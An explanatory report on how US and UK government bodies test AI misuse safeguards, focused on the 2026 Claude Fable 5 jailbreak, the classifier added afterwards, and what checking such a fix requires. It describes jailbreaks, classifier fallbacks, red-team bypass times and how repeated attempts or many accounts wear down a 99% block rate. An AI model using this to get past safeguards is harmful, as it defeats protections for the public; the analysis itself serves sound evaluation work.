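# Government tests of AI safety fixes and the weight of results that are not published

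## Who tests AI safeguards for governments, and how results reach the public

Companies that develop advanced AI models build safeguards, which are measures meant to stop people from using the models to do harm, such as planning a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. When someone finds a way past a safeguard and the developer changes it, the change needs testing. Developers do much of this testing themselves. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a government body sometimes does it too, with the developer's consent, and the public may hear the results only from the developer.

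### Safeguards and the attacks on them

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, issued in February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, the British testing body, describes misuse safeguards as technical interventions that keep users from "eliciting harmful information or actions from models". As a harmless example, suppose a school gives its pupils a maths tutor built on an AI model and does not want it to hand over finished homework. The developer can train the model to decline and offer a hint instead. It can add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful, so that a full solution does not reach the pupil even if the tutor writes one. It can also suspend the accounts of pupils who keep trying. The institute classes the first two measures as system safeguards and the suspension as an access safeguard. A third category, maintenance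 safeguards, covers measures that keep the others effective as people find new ways around them.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. One pupil might ask the tutor for a short play in which a character reads out the solution to exercise 7. If that works for exercise 7 but fails for exercise 8, the jailbreak is narrow. Another pupil might find a paragraph that anyone can paste above any exercise to get the answer every time. This is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because, once found, they can be shared and reused, whereas a narrow one requires new work for each question.

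Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The school could pay a few clever older pupils to spend a week trying to extract answers before the younger ones get access. If they report the trick with the play and the developer retrains the classifier to catch it, that change is a fix. The older pupils could then validate the fix by trying again. Validating a fix means that someone other than the developer tests whether it does what the developer claims.

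Safeguard tests don't measure whether the school's tutor is good at maths. That takes a capability test, which measures what a model can do. Safeguard testers assume the model can do something and measure how hard it is to make it do so against the developer's wishes. Refusals hide ability, so capability testers prefer a model with its safeguards off. The US testing body often receives such models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). To find out whether a safety fix works, testers need the safeguards on, in the same configuration (the exact combination of model, classifiers and settings) that users receive. So the news that a government "evaluated" a model does not by itself mean that anyone attacked its safeguards.

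### The two government bodies

Both bodies date from November 2023. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST's response to an executive order by President Biden (ANSI, *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*).

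CAISI changed its name again after President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains the change. Most documents about the center's tests predate it and use the name CAISI.

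The center's work changed little with its latest renaming. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those in the Commerce Department's 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* almost word for word. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems, including for backdoors. CAISI tests the safeguards of American models too, at the developers' invitation, although the list does not mention this task. Lutnick's statement did mention finding vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

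The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists safeguards among the institute's subjects, along with cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and influence on people. MLex reported that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025.

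### Access by agreement

Both bodies rely on developers to give them access to unreleased models. The American institute made its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements continue under updated terms, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

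The 2026 agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part. NIST described the agreements' aims as sharing information, prompting voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities. It did not mention publishing results.

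UK AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, and its review of 2025 mentions wider government memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. Microsoft reached its agreement with UK AISI on the same day as it signed with CAISI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work with CAISI on better methods of adversarial testing, and research with UK AISI on high-risk capabilities and how well safeguards contain them. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes its own work with Microsoft in the same terms.

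On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a further arrangement, a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CAISI has a role in the framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot look up the rules of the American tests or their results.

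Six companies also signed a White House accord on 29 September, agreeing to an independent outside auditor or evaluator, among other controls. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

### From access to release

The fullest public descriptions of what happens during a pre-release test come from the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day in September, both describe a process closer to a loop than to the formal sequence of steps. In that sequence, the developer and the government body sign an agreement, the developer gives the testers access to the model, the testers work on it for some weeks and report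 privately, and the developer makes changes before releasing the model.

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI probed again, sometimes using a configuration OpenAI had built for the next round. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, and others led to changes in OpenAI's policy enforcement or further training of its classifiers.

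The testers had far more access and information than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, model variants without certain guardrails, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic gave both governments' testers versions of its models ranging from wholly unprotected to fully guarded, so that they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. The use of an unprotected model therefore doesn't prove that a test was only about capabilities. Anthropic also let the testers see the classifiers' scores directly. A flaw found with this much access may be very hard for an outsider to find, and withstanding these testers is stronger evidence for a safeguard than withstanding attacks from the public.

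Government testing can continue after a product is released. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but red-teamed the released product, and Anthropic's classifiers went through government testing before and after deployment. When CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI does not say in its account whether CAISI then tested the fixes.

### Four ways a result becomes public

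The testers report to the developer, so the public learns the results only if the testers or the developer decide to release them. These releases take roughly four forms.

The most informative form of publication is a full report by the tester, with methods and results. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December, and published both evaluations. UK AISI cites the Claude test as one that covered safeguards. It has continued to publish evaluations of named commercial models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026, though according to its list of posts, those two dealt with cyber capabilities.

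CAISI has published few of its evaluations. By May 2026 its total stood at more than 40, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST described these evaluations as "completed" and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* as "run", so the total is not a count of published reports. NIST's own list of CAISI's posts, which extends well past May, shows only about half a dozen evaluations of particular models. Apart from joint work with the British in 2024, they concern Chinese systems such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Most of the 40 therefore remain private, and NIST has not said how many of them tested safeguards. CAISI is unlikely to have become more open since May, because the administration reportedly told it in June to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability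 reports amid national security push*).

A tester may instead publish a summary, and these vary widely in detail. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled two years of testing and concluded that every system tested was open to some form of bypass. Because the results were pooled, they don't show whether a particular fix to a particular model held. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post that accompanied the two company accounts of September 2025, contains no findings and directs readers to the websites of the companies whose systems were tested. CAISI's note on the same work does the same.

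Next is a passage in the developer's system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests and safeguards of a new model. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the related term "model card".) The developer decides which of the tester's results to include and how to word them. A developer can also report the tester's findings in a blog post. In one such post, OpenAI told the public that UK AISI thought OpenAI's biological safeguards had become substantially stronger over the collaboration. UK AISI sent its own readers to that post, so it presumably did not object to the paraphrase, but this does not let anyone check the judgement behind it.

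The least informative form of publication is a one-sentence verdict in an announcement, with no method, numbers or description of the configuration tested. For example, Anthropic stated that US government researchers found the safeguard it added to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 "extraordinarily strong".

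## The Fable 5 fix: what was claimed and what was shown

Anthropic published the "extraordinarily strong" verdict on 30 June 2026, in the post announcing Fable 5's return after more than two weeks offline. The verdict covers both the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch, which researchers at Amazon had got past, and the one Anthropic added in June.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few vetted partners for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for general use. Its classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult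 (though not impossible)".

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed those safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, reports that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

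Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. A letter imposing export controls followed at 5:21 p.m. Export controls are licensing rules on who may receive a technology. These applied to every foreign national, including U.S. residents and Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone.

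Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he had given no specifics about the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

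People who knew of the Amazon report disagreed about how bad it was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* carried the most alarming account, that the workaround unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic shared with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

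Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier intended to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June officials let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). That determination covered the use of Mythos 5 by approved organisations, so it is not a finding about Fable 5's new classifier. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

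### The demand for unbreakable guardrails

While Fable 5 was offline, WIRED reported that White House officials had told Anthropic to make the model impossible to jailbreak before they would approve its release. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) summarizes the response from security experts, who said nobody can do this with current technology. Researchers keep finding new ways past every safeguard that developers build.

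Anthropic agreed with the experts. It had an obvious interest in doing so, but it had also taken this position before the dispute began, when it wrote "though not impossible" in the system card. In its 12 June statement, it added that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually. It said it aimed to make narrow jailbreaks the only kind that is easy to develop, and to detect and shut down the rest through monitoring.

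Testing also could not confirm that a model met the officials' demand, because someone else may succeed even after testers have tried many prompts and failed with all of them. When the government let Fable 5 return, the new classifier still missed some attempts to use the technique it was built to stop, according to Anthropic's own figure. If WIRED's account is right, officials accepted less than they had asked for. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded them.

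### What Lutnick wrote

The best evidence of the government's reasons is Lutnick's letter of 30 June to Anthropic, which Reuters saw. He wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to tell it of any malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

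These are promises about future conduct. In the passages that news outlets have quoted, Lutnick mentions no test of the new classifier, no block rate and no finding by CAISI. The closest he comes is a reference to BIS's "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, which he also posted on X. Diversion here means the models reaching users whom the government wants to keep them from. BIS may well have used test results to assess that risk, but Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity is also relevant to it, and Lutnick did not say how much weight each was given. In another post, which Fox Business quoted, he said that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That confirms some kind of review but not its method or results.

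A summary line for *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (James, 2026) states that Commerce withdrew the controls "after testing confirmed weaker models could do the same thing". Anthropic ran and reported that testing itself, and Lutnick did not cite it in any of the quoted passages.

### The 99% figure

Anthropic's first claim is that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic did not say who measured this, but it probably did so itself, since it credits CAISI by name elsewhere in the same passage. Amazon helped review the report and the evidence, but Anthropic did not say whether Amazon's researchers retried their method on the new classifier.

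Anthropic published only the percentage. It did not give the number of attempts, which readers would need to judge how precise the figure is, or explain what counted as a "case". The testers might have sent Amazon's original prompts repeatedly, applied the same prompts to different software, or reworded them each time to get past the classifier. The last would be by far the hardest and most realistic test, because an attacker who is blocked will usually rephrase the request. A classifier trained on the examples in a report should recognise those examples, but it may do worse on variants that its trainers did not think of. Anthropic's wording ("the specific technique") does not make clear whether anyone tried such variants.

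There is also no figure for how often the old safeguards stopped the technique. The published number for the new classifier could therefore reflect a modest improvement, if the old safeguards already stopped it nine times in ten, or a large one, if they almost never did.

The fix's effect on harmless requests is just as hard to judge. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags these requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. It said it would work to reduce these errors. Without knowing the size of the increase, it is hard to interpret the 99% block rate, because a classifier can reach any block rate by refusing enough requests, even 100% if it stops every question about code.

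### What gets through

Anthropic says that when the classifier misses an attempt, the model "may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker". It did not say who judged the answers, how many they read or what they compared them with, and it published no examples, not even redacted ones. It also did not say what kind of attacker it had in mind, which matters because a hint that is too vague for a beginner may be enough for an expert.

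Anthropic had made a similar judgement soon after the launch, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company replied that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it had examined the examples and found that some did not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information already in public sources. The definition is sensible, since a safeguard against cyberattacks has not failed if the model only repeats textbook material. But in both cases Anthropic set the threshold for harm and also decided whether the answers met it.

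After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block, in four categories from prohibited to benign use. Graders could have made the claim easier to check by sorting the missed answers into these categories and reporting the counts. Anthropic has not said that anyone did this.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic gave more detail for its third claim, that Fable 5 had done nothing in Amazon's report that weaker models could not do. It said its own testing showed that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it named Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also said that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, and it listed eight models, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

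The models are named, so an outsider with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic's post alone is not enough, because it does not identify the vulnerabilities or give the prompts. A reader also can't tell how many tries each model had or how much guidance it received. Guidance can decide the outcome of such a test, because finding a flaw somewhere in a large program is much harder than finding it after someone has pointed to the right file. A weak model may find the flaw only with that help.

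Other accounts give the claim some support. Moussouris thought the researchers had obtained the sort of help that defenders need from AI and that the model was meant to give. A company source told Thomas and colleagues that the vulnerabilities had been known and patched earlier. Moussouris's account is more useful because she is outside the company and had read the report, although Anthropic chose to show it to her and Axios did not say that she ran her own tests.

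Even if the comparison is entirely right, it shows only that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 was ordinary. It does not show whether the same method could have got out something extraordinary, which is what the alarming account in Fox Business depends on. To find out, testers would have to try the technique on problems that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can solve and see whether the safeguards held. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it reported no such experiment.

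Anthropic says the safeguards let the behaviour through because it was a borderline case. The company sets its classifiers to refuse some requests it believes are harmless, which leaves a buffer, called the safety margin, between the requests it allows and the dangerous ones. It made Fable 5's margin wider than that of any earlier model. On this account, Amazon's researchers got only requests within this margin past the classifiers.

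That fits the vulnerability finding, since Anthropic later listed finding flaws that other models can already find as a low-risk activity, which the classifiers block only in part. It fits the exploit code less well. In the same list, Anthropic classed exploit development as high-risk, among the things Fable 5 should refuse, and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic may not count a simple demonstration that even Haiku 4.5 can write as exploit development, but it has not said so.

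Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If that comparison holds, the 99% figure measures how often the new classifier blocks something that the fallback model can produce. The safeguards are mainly meant to restrict capabilities that only Fable 5 has, and Anthropic published no block rate for attempts to use those.

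### "Extraordinarily strong"

The fourth claim is the only one that rests on a named outside tester. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested its "prior and new safeguards" and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not put the verdict in quotation marks, so the words may be its own. "Agree" suggests that the company held the view first and the researchers then accepted it. Anthropic did not say whether they put this in a written report, said it in a meeting or approved the sentence before it was published. It is also unclear whether the "researchers from" CAISI were speaking for the center.

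Nothing else about the test is public. Anthropic did not say how long the researchers spent, how many attacks they tried, whether any succeeded or how much inside access they had. It gave no criterion for "strong" and no baseline for comparison. The only measure of effort it has published is in its 12 June statement, where it said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" before launch. Anthropic did not give CAISI's share of that total, and all of those hours predate the fix.

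CAISI's verdict of "extraordinarily strong" covers the prior safeguards, which Amazon's researchers bypassed, so it can't mean that nobody gets through. UK AISI also got through when it tested the launch version of Fable 5. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked on single queries about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, SC Media reported. After about two days it had extended the approach to multi-step tasks. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, worked against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. These results are compatible with CAISI's verdict, since a safeguard can be far better than its rivals even if experts can bypass it within hours. They are also much more informative than the verdict, because they include who attacked what and for how long.

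The verdict uses one adjective for both sets of safeguards, so it does not show whether the fix worked. It would be just as true if the new classifier had added nothing to defences that were already very good. Testing the fix would mean trying Amazon's technique on the old configuration and then on the new one. CAISI's researchers may have done this, but Anthropic did not say so. Press reports made the claim look narrower and more relevant than it was. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, left out the word "prior" and wrote that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and described them as "extraordinarily strong", under a heading that called them "US-approved".

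Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department appears to have publicly confirmed, qualified or contradicted the verdict. Their silence is poor evidence that they disagree with it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that, within days of President Trump's 2 June executive order on AI, CAISI was told to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI may therefore not have been free to discuss a test it ran later that month.

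In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of BIS, appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis before it imposed the controls, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He said the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models" (S&P Global, 2026). S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no results from those assessments, either for the safeguards that Amazon's researchers bypassed or for the classifier that Anthropic added afterwards.

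## What checking a fix involves

### Four claims about a fix

A developer who announces that a fix works may be making any of four claims. The narrowest is that the reported attack no longer works, so anyone who repeats what Amazon's researchers did gets blocked. A broader claim is that close variants also fail, such as the same trick in other words or on other software. The third claim is broader still: the safeguard as a whole is hard to beat by any method. The fourth is that the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on how many people would try to get past the safeguard, what they would get and what harm they could do with it. Strictly speaking, validating a fix means testing one of these claims on a stated configuration.

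Evidence for one claim may not establish the others. The maths tutor from the school example might refuse to write a play in which a character reads out exercise 7, but still write a radio script that does the same. A safeguard can also be hard to beat overall even if the reported attack sometimes works. And the risk from a weak safeguard may be acceptable if the model can't do much damage.

Anthropic's 99% figure is the block rate for the reported attack, and the company gave no figure for close variants. The verdict it attributed to CAISI is about the safeguards as a whole. Readers easily confuse the figure with the verdict. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article published after Fable 5's return, says CAISI "independently" verified the 99% figure. But Anthropic gave the block rate and CAISI's opinion in separate sentences, and attributed only the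 opinion to CAISI.

In its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, the AI Security Institute asks developers to write down, before any testing, what their safeguards must achieve, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. Developers then describe the safeguards they plan to use, collect evidence that these are good enough, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan together suffice. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in showing the final justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version, redacted if necessary. The principles cover a developer's whole set of safeguards rather than single repairs, but a repair also needs a written requirement, because without one nobody can say whether blocking 99% of attempts is a pass or a fail.

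The claim about acceptable risk takes the most work to support. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom were at UK AISI, show how a hypothetical developer could argue for it. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each person succeeds with and how long that takes. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer would have been). The developer then estimates how much the extra time needed to get around the safeguards would deter a novice, whom Clymer and colleagues define as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

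Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a novice needs 50 weeks to prepare an attack without AI and 20 weeks with an unprotected model. If the model's safeguards take 25 weeks to beat, the attack takes 45 weeks in total, which is only slightly faster than working without AI, and few additional people will complete it. If the safeguards take two weeks to beat, the total is 22 weeks, and many more people might complete it.

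Red-teamers can measure how many weeks it takes to beat the safeguards. Estimating how long novices would persist depends partly on expert judgement, and someone still has to decide how much risk is too much. The American testers are still working out their methods for part of this assessment. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift, the extra ability that a model gives someone who wants to do harm.

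### The original attack on the right model

In a retest, the tester first repeats the reported attack on the old version to make sure it succeeds. Without this step, the attack's failure on the new version wouldn't show that the fix works, because the tester may have copied a prompt wrongly or missed a setting that the attack needs. Running the attack on both versions also gives the before-and-after comparison that Anthropic's post lacks. To do this, the tester needs the exact prompts, and the developer has to keep the old configuration running.

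The tester also has to confirm that the new configuration is the one users get. Clymer and colleagues allow the safeguards in a test to be weaker than those in the product, since attackers who fail against the weaker set should also fail against the stronger one. Testing stronger safeguards than the product has gives false comfort, because the results provide little evidence of how well the product's weaker safeguards work.

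Outside evaluators who tested Fable 5 in June, in the few days before Anthropic withdrew it, had trouble telling which model had answered their prompts, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. In Anthropic's own apps, when a classifier flagged a prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. Those who used the API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model, got a refusal unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 retry the prompt.

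How a tester counted blocked answers could change a score a lot. Vals AI, a testing company, gave Fable 5 a graduate-level science test, and the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 stood in for the blocked answers. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 could take over partway through a task.

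These evaluators were measuring capability, but the same confusion can cause two errors in a test of safeguards. A tester who overlooks the log may credit Fable 5 with an exploit that Opus 4.8 wrote, and so report a jailbreak that never happened. Anthropic said that some of the examples in Pliny the Liberator's claimed jailbreak came from another model. The tester may also count a long task as blocked because Opus 4.8 finished it, even though Fable 5 found the vulnerability before the switch. To avoid both errors, the tester needs a record of which model wrote each part of the answer and which classifier fired. The record also needs a date and version, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

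### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the tester now runs the reported attack 100 times on the new configuration and it fails every time. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 3%, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. By the usual 95% standard, the tester can therefore rule out success rates above roughly 3%, but not lower ones. After 300 straight failures, the limit is about 1%.

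If none of n attempts succeeds, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the 95% upper limit on the success rate, which is close to 3/n. A lower limit requires proportionally more attempts, and bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 without a success.

This is why it matters that the number of attempts behind Anthropic's figure is missing. One success in 200 attempts and five in 1,000 both give a block rate of 99.5%, but the smaller test can't exclude a true success rate of 2.3%, while the larger one rules out anything much above 1%.

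A 99% block rate is a modest obstacle to an attacker who can keep trying, if nothing else gets in the way. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 50% at 69 attempts, 63% at 100 and 95% at 300. Someone with a short program that sends prompts automatically could make 300 attempts in an afternoon. A single success may not be enough, however. An attack that needs five separate answers would take 500 attempts on average, and Anthropic says the answers that get past its new classifier lack the detail an attacker needs.

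Attackers usually face other obstacles, such as account bans. If the developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1% success rate has less than a 10% chance of getting through before the ban, and needs ten accounts to make 100 attempts. Bans are awkward to include in a test because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses, and their results become more erratic. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing bans separately from the other safeguards. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team works out how large that penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. A tester who switches bans off and skips the second test will make the product look weaker than it is.

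Correlated failures distort the numbers in the other direction. If a tester tries ten wordings 30 times each and never succeeds, the rule above gives a limit of 1% for the 300 attempts. But a classifier that blocks a wording once may well block it every time. If so, repeating each wording adds no information, the sample is effectively ten, and the limit is about 26%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) addresses a similar problem in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, rather than in jailbreaks. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions the benchmark's makers picked. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that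 evaluators often publish one number without saying which of the two they mean. Anthropic's 99% figure is ambiguous in the same way.

Keller and colleagues also separate variation between questions from variation between a model's repeated answers to the same question. In one example, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their results on the table problems varied less between tries at the same problem, but more from problem to problem, than their results on the arguments. A safeguard tester would want the same breakdown, because a 1% success rate might mean that every wording gets through once in 100 tries, or that one wording in 100 gets through every time. The second is worse, because whoever finds that wording can keep using it and pass it on.

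For this breakdown, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It often gave narrower margins of error than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions, which they want evaluators to disclose. No such method fully carries over to jailbreaks. Benchmark questions can represent a larger population of questions, but an attacker does not pick prompts at random from a population. He searches for one that works, using each refusal to decide what to try next.

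### Attackers who adapt

To test close variants, the tester changes the attack piece by piece. With Amazon's technique, the tester might reword the request, use another programming language, point the model at different software or spread the request over several messages. A fixed list of variants is a useful start, but it's better to let a skilled person see what the classifier blocks and adjust, as a real attacker would. In the example safety case, red-teamers may send any input they like and take the harmful requests in any order. They should also be more competent than the attackers they stand in for, with comparable resources and a good reason to try hard.

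Even a good red team has only weeks to look for flaws that attackers can search for indefinitely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore proposes giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser thresholds. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. Anthropic wrote that it trained the June classifier while "working closely with the government", but did not say whether the officials or researchers who helped also tested it.

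The developer should not see the variants in advance either, because it could train the classifier on them and pass the test without fixing the broader problem. NIST keeps test data from model developers in an evaluation programme it launched in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy is harder to keep when a safeguard test runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it retain their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation of the model because that would have exposed its private questions. A safeguard tester who accepts the same terms should assume that each set of variants can serve as an unseen test only once.

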